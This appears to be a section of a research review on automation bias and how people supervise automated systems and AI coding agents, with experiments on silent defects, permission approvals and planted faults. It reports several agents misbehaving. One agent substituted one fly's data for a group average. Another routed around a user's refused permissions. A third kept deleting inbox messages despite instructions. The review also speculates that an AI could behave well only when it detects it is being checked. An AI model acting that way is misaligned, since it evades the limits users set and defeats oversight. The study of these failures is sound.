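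Undetected failures rise when the share missed grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Nobody can miss more than 100% of failures, so a tenfold improvement in the machine can be followed by more undetected failures only if the supervisor used to miss fewer than 10%. The supervisor in the last row of the table missed 5% of the old machine's failures. If they miss 80% of the new machine's, undetected failures rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per 1,000. The danger is greatest where supervision used to be very good or where the machine has improved only slightly.

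In the original flight-simulator experiment, people missed more faults in total with the constant computer, even though it was more reliable than the variable one. It left fewer than half as many faults for them to catch, but they missed nearly four times as large a share. The two computers also differed in consistency, so the experiment doesn't show that higher reliability alone would have this effect.

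Undetected faults can rise when a machine improves, even if the supervisor follows the checking rule perfectly. In the example with a threshold of one fault in 500, a supervisor whose machine makes 2.1 faults per 1,000 tasks checks everything, finds half of the faults and lets 1.05 through. If the machine improves to 1.9 faults per 1,000, checking costs more than it saves, so the supervisor stops and all 1.9 get through. The total cost per 1,000 tasks still falls, from $20,500 ($10,500 in losses and $10,000 in checks) to $19,000. This benefits someone who pays for both, but harms a third party who bears only the losses.

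Two other changes could cancel the advantage of the better machine in the table. An organisation might use it for more tasks, and if the number rose more than 2.5 times, undetected failures would exceed the old total. Each undetected failure might also do more harm, perhaps because people notice it later or because the machine now controls more of the job.

### Evidence on degrees of automation

Researchers have studied the last possibility by comparing machines with different degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. In a hospital, a system with a low degree of automation would point out abnormal symptoms. A system with a higher degree would offer a diagnosis, one with a still higher degree would recommend a treatment, and an automatic infusion pump would deliver it.

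Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then averaged the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. With more automation, people and machine together did better while the machine worked (0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those used to more automation did worse (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People used to more automation also tended to be less aware of the situation (−0.29).

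Performance after a breakdown seemed to fall most steeply when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In experiments that spanned this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory. The overall correlation of −0.34 came from nine experiments, five of which showed a decline. Because many papers reported no effect sizes, Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly, so the correlations do not indicate how large the differences were.

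The meta-analysis does not show whether more automation makes a system less safe overall, because it measured how people cope with failures and not how often failures occur. If a higher degree of automation saves $5 on each task that goes well and adds $2,000 to the cost of each failure, it is worth having as long as fewer than about one task in 400 fails. The measure of performance after a breakdown also applies to people who have to take over, whereas people have no reason to take over when a failure is silent.

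Most of the participants were students, and the professionals don't clearly show the same pattern. Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic controllers, whose results were among the 18, showed no trade-off on this measure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not significantly worsen their handling of failures or reduce their workload, and it improved their situation awareness.

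Three of the four researchers who replied had worked on the meta-analysis. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the plant failed but the computerised system never did, and one would expect a working assistant to help people deal with a broken valve. The test of awareness asked crews which measurements were important, but not what the values were at the time, so an operator could have scored well without knowing whether the valve was open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The crews reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this result deserved more weight.

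These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a refutation, which Jamieson and Skraaning came close to doing. But the objection about the valve may separate plant faults from automation failures too sharply. Skraaning and Jamieson later argued that automation often goes wrong because something it relies on has failed, while its own logic works as designed. The Royal Majesty's autopilot, for example, steered correctly but relied on a false position. An experiment in which the plant fails and the assistant keeps working is relevant to such accidents, provided the fault also misleads the assistant.

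In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that nobody can predict from general data how people will perform with them. If so, we can learn little about nuclear crews from studies of students, but also little about other workplaces from one simulator. The evidence for a lumberjack effect is fairly good for novices in laboratory tasks, but too thin to show whether professionals experience it. Wickens and colleagues also regard that question as open.

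### Assumptions that fail for some AI systems

The checking rule and the estimate of 1/(n + 2) suit a machine that does the same job in the same way for years. They are less reliable for AI systems whose developers update them often, or whose users give them harder work as confidence grows. A record of 498 successes counts in full only if the fault rate has stayed the same. If the system changes every 300 tasks, and its old record is no evidence about the new version, no version will reach 498 successes and the supervisor should never stop checking.

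The estimate also treats each task as a separate test. Suppose an AI system handles work in batches of 50 similar tasks, and any error it makes in one task recurs throughout the batch. Five hundred successes then count as only ten independent ones, and the expected fault rate is 1/12, or about 8%. Faults that occur together can also disable the check, as when the aircraft highlighting failed along with the other system in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*. An AI checker with the same blind spots as the first system would have a much lower d than its record on other faults suggests.

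Some faults may cost far more than any a supervisor has seen. If 99 faults in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is $109,900, and checking is worth its cost until the fault rate falls below about one in 5,500. A supervisor who had seen only the $10,000 faults would stop checking at one in 500. As the worst possible loss grows, the fault rate at which it makes sense to stop checking approaches zero, and no record of a practical length could justify leaving the work unchecked. This applies more to an AI system that can delete a company's data or move its money than to one that drafts letters.

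Finally, the rule assumes that checked and unchecked work are equally likely to contain faults. This assumption can fail because people check what is easy to check. A programmer may test the parts of an AI system's code that have a clear right answer and skim the rest, where mistakes may be more common. It can also fail because whoever or whatever is being checked adapts to the checks. The Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel just before an alarm satisfied the monitor without watching the road, and training could similarly produce an AI system that works carefully only where it detects signs of a check. A gauge or a GPS receiver cannot adapt in this way. If an AI system does, even 10,000 verified successes measure only how it performs when it is being checked.

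## Supervising AI agents

Someone watching a gauge knows the normal range and only has to notice when the reading leaves it. An AI agent receives a goal in ordinary language, works out its own steps and returns a program, an analysis or a booked flight. Many different results could be acceptable, and the supervisor often has no independent source to check them against, such as the Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty. A flawed result also tends to read as smoothly as a sound one. Much of the research is on coding agents, which write and run software, because programmers were the first to use agents widely and researchers can check whether a program works.

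### Right answer, wrong method

In a computational biology laboratory, scientists asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the margin the scientists had set, and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. Passi and Singh (2026) describe the case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society.

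These scientists could compare the result with a correct answer, which few supervisors can do, and the comparison still did not expose the fault. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy.

The project's lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0, and MATLAB numbers them from 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

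Reading an agent's records can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities farthest apart from west to east where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person with a list of the birthplaces and a map could probably have checked the answer sooner. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but the explanation may be wrong, and it still comes from the system being checked.

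The fieldwork shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones because people become complacent, but they do not measure this. The flight-simulator experiments give the idea some support, though they used much less reliable machines.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 professional developers who used agents, 12 of them from the large technology company where the researchers worked. Most looked at the agent's reasoning only if something seemed odd, such as an unusually long run. They reviewed the finished code instead, and some took passing tests as proof that it was correct. Many had divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately, so it was reasonable not to monitor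 the agent as it worked. Skipping that monitoring is harder to justify when an agent runs for hours on a large task.

### Silent defects in working code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people review an AI agent's finished work. In the study, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, so the failure was silent. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they liked.

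In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would have learned very little about the code from participants' confidence ratings, because they were hardly higher when the defect had been resolved. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 for resolved silent defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones.

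In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, so the problem was mostly the kind of checking they did.

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Never produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 34 |
| Produced such evidence but did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to review its own code. Those checks took time but were unlikely to find the fault. The five who had the evidence in front of them but missed its meaning resemble the AutoCAMS students who opened every value they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

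People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent more of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that judged supervisors by keyboard activity could therefore reward those who resolve fewer defects.

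Programming skill predicted success. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success. A group of 36 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result makes sense if using agents mainly teaches people how to get work out of them rather than where a program is likely to go wrong.

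Participants did better in the second round, resolving 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised what they had found. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, and this feedback may have helped, as it did when Bahner and colleagues let students experience an aid's failures. It may also have made them suspicious of the experiment. One participant said that failing a task had made them think there might be a trap in the questions.

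Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what people did after a visible failure. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. One explanation is that a failure puts people on their guard and a single success relaxes them again, which would be a very fast form of learned carelessness.

The 1 in 11 comes from only six people. Even if the eleven tasks were independent, it would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Caution wearing off would also not fully explain such a low figure. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of silent defects, so detection should have returned to about that level. For it to drop to 9%, one success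 after a failure would have to make people much less careful than if there had been no failure. Chance, or some difference between these six people and the others, probably accounts for part of the gap.

The experiment used short exercises, and one participant admitted trying less hard because little was at stake. On the other hand, four of every six tasks contained a defect, and people find rare faults harder to spot than common ones, so real supervisors might do worse. Nobody in the study reviewed code written by a person, so the study can't show that people check an agent's work less well than a colleague's.

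### Gaps in written reasoning

Many agents display their reasoning as they work, and a supervisor might hope to find faults by reading it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well 800 people recruited online could do this. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable and its verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

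| Reasoning | Share who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |

The sensitivities are calculated with the formula from signal detection theory, using 15.5% as the false-alarm rate. They are rough because each person gave only one answer. But readers were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to a contradiction, so a general reluctance to report errors does not fully explain their low detection rate for missing steps.

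A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction in the text, because the reader has to know what should have been there. The agent that used one fly to stand for the group had left out a step. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning that six AI models produced for similar situations. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, though, so a reader who filled them in without complaint was not necessarily careless.

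People who noticed a flaw rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed a flaw rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who were shown sound reasoning. Unnoticed flaws therefore barely reduced trust in the system.

Wording also had a small effect. People reported errors in about 50% of explanations with hedged wording, such as "might" and "perhaps", and in about 40% of those with confident wording. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors without making them worse at recognising them.

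Moral judgements about pictures are very different from an agent's working notes, and mistakes in such judgements are harder to prove. The researchers also asked everyone directly whether there was an error. A supervisor reading an agent's reasoning during ordinary work gets no such reminder and may well notice fewer errors.

### Requests for approval

Many agents ask for permission before they delete a file, run a command or spend money, and a long job can produce hundreds of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, for example, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

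Refusing a request may not stop an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set. The study also suggests that people may keep approving requests because they are tired, in a hurry or acting out of habit, not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

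Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

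In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers who had seen the most requests may simply have been the fastest clickers.

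Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't harm anything of their own, and people protecting their own files would probably do better. Even so, 17% is very low for a danger that anyone reading the command was supposed to recognise.

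The requests can be worth reading even if programmers miss most of the dangerous ones. Suppose reading one takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth 20 cents, and a dangerous command would do $10,000 of damage. If programmers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, reading the requests is worth the cost when more than about one in 6,800 is dangerous. If they catch only 5%, the threshold is one in 2,500. This leaves out the cost of interrupting the programmer's other work, which may be much larger than 20 cents.

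Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them more selective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve or refuse each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

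The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then faced about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet they let through more of the unrequested actions, about 60% compared with about 40%. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under their rules. Fatigue is unlikely to explain so many approvals, since they had so few requests in a day. They may not have realised that the actions went beyond the task, or may have found them useful. Unrequested actions counted as overreach in the experiment whether or not the person minded them.

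### Less supervision or a different kind?

People more often let agents act without manual approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

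Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If approving requests one at a time catches as few problems as the experiment with paid testers suggests, users lose little by stopping and could give more attention to reviewing plans and results.

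Anthropic's internal figures fit this account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Stepping in less because there is less to correct is not complacency. However, Claude itself automatically classified whether tasks succeeded, and it could have counted silent failures as successes.

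The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but those who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if people stopped the agent no more often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with finding faults. When Anthropic sorted the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally.

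The comparison also involves different people at each level of experience. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months used the agent heavily, presumably found it useful, and may have been more willing to let it work alone from the start. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which somebody else reviews before it goes in. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, ordered by the reviewer's experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

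Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so general leniency does not explain the rise in approval of agents' pull requests. The agents' later changes were also no smaller than their earlier ones. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise, because reviewers who had only learned that agents were reliable would approve more but inspect just as closely.

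The fall in comments does not show that reviewers inspected the code less closely. Reviewers comment mainly when they find something to discuss, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments, even from a reviewer who read every line. Better code would also explain why the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. The agents were updated during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The median time before a review arrived also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but a pull request can spend most of that time waiting for somebody to open it.

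Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests outright, compared with 97% approval for permission requests. People seem to judge finished work but treat a permission request as something to get past. This suggests that some users really have changed how they supervise agents, which is probably an improvement where they use the time to test the result.

Approvals and interruptions don't measure how much people check, though, and people can't interrupt a failure they haven't noticed. They can also notice a failure too late. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it did not stop when she told it to. Showing that experienced users supervise better would require comparing how many real or planted faults they and less experienced users catch. Dissanayake and colleagues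 came closest to doing this, and found no advantage for people who used agents more.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent must pursue their own goal while judging the agent's actions and predicting their effects, and the agent produces more material than anyone could read. Under that load, they fall back on quick judgements and approve what the agent does. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge had warned.

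They then extend the feedback between apparent success and reduced checking to the agent's training. Developers often use people's approval to judge how well a system did. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then get less scrutiny, whatever its quality. An agent that could predict which work its supervisor was unlikely to inspect might also confine its failures to that work.

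The paper reviews existing research and makes an argument, but reports no new measurements. Other researchers have measured some of the weaknesses it describes, including how poorly people detect silent defects and dangerous commands. The evidence for lost skill is thinner and mostly concerns people who use AI to do a task. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but those people were not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone supervises. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

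It is also unclear whether supervision itself causes the damage. A programmer who hands all their coding to an agent may lose skill whether or not they review the results, and careful reviewing might even preserve some of it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people got better at finding silent defects over a single session in which they learned how their earlier work had turned out. One session is much too short to refute a claim about months of use, but the result suggests that the effect of supervising depends on whether people find out about their mistakes.

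Passi, who also worked on the interviews with developers and the Data & Society fieldwork, is an author of all three publications, so they support one another less than if three separate teams had written them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the person has to authorise. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people could never learn to do it. Their stronger reply is that agents are changing quickly, so a supervisor who has learned where one version goes wrong may have to start again with the next.

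## What keeps supervisors checking

The more successful ways to make supervisors check more mostly change the work itself, for example by making sure that supervisors come across more faults. Telling them to check more, or giving them a colleague who also checks, is easy but has not worked well in experiments.

### Instructions and a second person

Skitka (2000) tested these simple remedies together in *Automation bias and errors*, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. In the study, 144 students flew the same kind of simulation as in the earlier experiment with an unreliable aid and accurate gauges. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone and the other 96 in pairs.

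The students also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to check them. The rest learned that they had to check and were also taught about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

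Students who knew only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. The "Verify" prompt had no effect either, because it appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so students couldn't use it to tell which to doubt. The explanation of automation bias reduced the average to 2.59, which was about a third lower than for students who knew only that they could check, but still 43% of the wrong instructions.

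None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because a wrong instruction on the screen can remind people of their training, but nothing prompts them to look elsewhere when the aid gives no alert. Similarly, in Bahner and colleagues' study, most students who had been warned but had never seen the aid fail overlooked the first fault it missed.

Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, which is surprising. If two partners watched independently and each missed 31% of the unannounced events, the average in this experiment, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). A drop that large would have been easy to detect with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone.

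The partners were not independent, though. They watched the same screen, and the aid's silence could reassure them both. The student acting as co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and may have assumed that the pilot was watching. A companion simulation at NASA found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of pilots, but no pilots flew alone for comparison. A second person who works separately and from different evidence might do much better.

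### Accountability

Holding supervisors accountable for mistakes raises L in the checking rule for those who would otherwise bear only a small part of the loss. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some of the 181 students taking part that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors.

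Someone whose employer holds them accountable for speed has a reason to check less. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, makes this point about bank staff in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. The article describes a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 27% chose misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, second only to automation bias at 34%.

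Accountability had less effect on professionals. In the simulator study with the false engine-fire message, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also made some of the airline pilots accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots could already lose their licences and possibly their lives through mistakes in flight, so being accountable to an experimenter may add little for them, whereas a student in an experiment has almost nothing else at stake.

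When Mosier and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. An airline that made careless pilots feel accountable would not necessarily change how they fly, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### Giving some of the work back

In the flight simulator, people who let a computer monitor the engine gauges soon stopped noticing its failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether it would help to have people monitor the gauges themselves for a while. Participants steered, managed fuel and supervised the automated gauges in three half-hour sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session.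 In another, people did so only if their detection of failures had fallen below a set standard. A comparison group kept the automation throughout.

Everyone detected few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more in the remaining 40 minutes.

Part of the benefit of taking over may come from having more faults to find. In the original version of this simulation, ten minutes of manual work would provide as many faults to find as 80 minutes of supervising the computer that caught 87.5% of them. Taking over also breaks the habit of not looking, and this experiment can't separate the two effects or show whether the improvement would last until the next day.

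Doing some of the work by hand is a better remedy for gauges than for AI agents, because watching a gauge takes no longer than supervising a computer that watches it. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to review an agent's work on a task and three hours to do the task alone. Reviewing twenty tasks takes 200 minutes, but doing one of them by hand and reviewing the rest takes 370, nearly twice as long. That might be worth the extra time if it also preserved the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade, but few employers would do it just to improve checking.

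Training people to divide their attention avoids this cost. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the trainer keeps changing which matters most, so they learn to move their attention deliberately. This seems well suited to people who neglect a reliable machine because other work competes for their attention. It also differs from simple practice, which did not reduce complacency in Singh, Tiwari and Singh's experiment. However, few experiments have tested whether it helps people notice a machine's failures, and it would do little for those who look at the right value without taking it in.

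### Planted faults

Most airport baggage screeners will never see a real bomb. To keep them looking, many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag. The software then tells screeners that the threat was fictional if they flag the bag, or shows them what they missed if they let it pass.

Planted threats counter the prevalence effect by making targets seem less rare. The table uses the earlier example of an inspector with a sensitivity of 2 who tries to make as few errors as possible when five items in 1,000 are faulty. It shows the effect of adding planted faults that look just like real ones.

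| Planted faults added | Share of all items faulty | Best criterion | Real faults found (of 5) | False alarms (of 995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 3.65 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 47 | 5% | 2.47 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 137 | 12.5% | 2 | 2.5 | 23 |

With 47 planted faults, the inspector finds about a third of the real ones, but also raises seven false alarms and has 47 more items to inspect. The inspector has become more willing to report a fault, but no better at telling faulty items from good ones.

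Wolfe and colleagues' bursts of common targets provide some support for this, since they too raised both detection and false alarms. The benefit is much harder to confirm at airports, which can count how many planted threats their screeners catch but encounter too few real bombs to show whether screeners catch more of those as well.

The feedback from planted faults may matter as much as the higher rate. A silent failure makes the system seem more reliable, but whoever planted a fault can prevent this by telling the supervisor afterwards that they missed it. An organisation also learns how likely its reviewers are to find a fault, the d in the checking rule, which it would otherwise have to guess.

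According to American Banker, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies occasionally insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Anthropic did something similar when it slipped a dangerous command among its testers' permission requests, though it did so to measure the testers' performance rather than improve it.

Planting a convincing error in an AI system's work is harder than adding an image of a gun to an X-ray of a suitcase, because someone has to write an error that resembles the mistakes the system really makes. If people learn to catch only the kinds of failure they have met, as the AutoCAMS students seemed to, reviewers who practise on invented citations may get no better at noticing a missing step. They may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style. The organisation also has to remove every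 planted error, including those reviewers missed, before the work reaches a customer or a running program.

Measuring an individual reviewer would also take a long time. If someone reviews ten pieces of work a day and one in twenty contains a planted error, they will see 20 planted errors in 40 working days. If they catch eight, their estimated detection rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A team of ten would give a fairly precise average over the same period. Since alertness after a failure may wear off quickly, spreading the errors through the year is probably better than planting them all in one annual exercise.

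### Confidence displays and deciding first

Supervisors could check more efficiently if they knew when a machine was likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter tested this idea in 2006 with instructor pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions using an aid that advised them about the ice. Some saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence in its advice, while others knew only how reliable it was overall. The pilots with the display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse what they had done when it wasn't working.

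A confidence display can help only if it shows lower confidence when the machine is wrong. It does not protect against errors shown with full confidence, and it may even discourage people from checking for them.

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did. People disliked the designs that worked best, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction would tend to reject them.

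Deciding first is practical for a doctor reading a scan or answering a short question, as in Chanda and colleagues' study. It is much less practical when an agent has spent hours writing a program, because the supervisor would have to write the program too. The supervisor could instead write down beforehand the conditions a correct result must meet, which takes less work. For example, a programmer reviewing the customer-charges task in *Looks Fine to Me* could have noted that a charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero.

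### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an AI system's output lead people to adopt its wrong answers. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant built for the study had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence level.

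Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, got either no help or a selection of this material. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low and its accuracy was only 60.5%.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
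| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Only the display of search results and quotations significantly improved it. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict alone did not significantly increase errors, but adding a confidence level did, even though the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. This contrasts with the result for the icing display. One possible reason is that the pilots could see how the aircraft responded to their actions, while someone judging a sentence gets no comparable sign that the advice was bad.

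Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. Seeing both neither helped nor harmed them. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

The benefit of showing only evidence did not last. By a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the fullest display made them significantly less accurate overall. Apparently, help that is useful to beginners can hinder people who have learned to do the task well.

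The assistant was wrong on about two in five of the sentences analysed, so the study is about how people weigh unreliable advice. A supervisor who had just read a thousand accurate sentences might not open the quotations at all.

Rishub Jain also led a follow-up with harder and more varied questions, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). On questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

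Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. It doesn't meet the test Jain and colleagues used, because wrong suggestions did not make people less accurate than they were without help. Better evidence of over-reliance is that people tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

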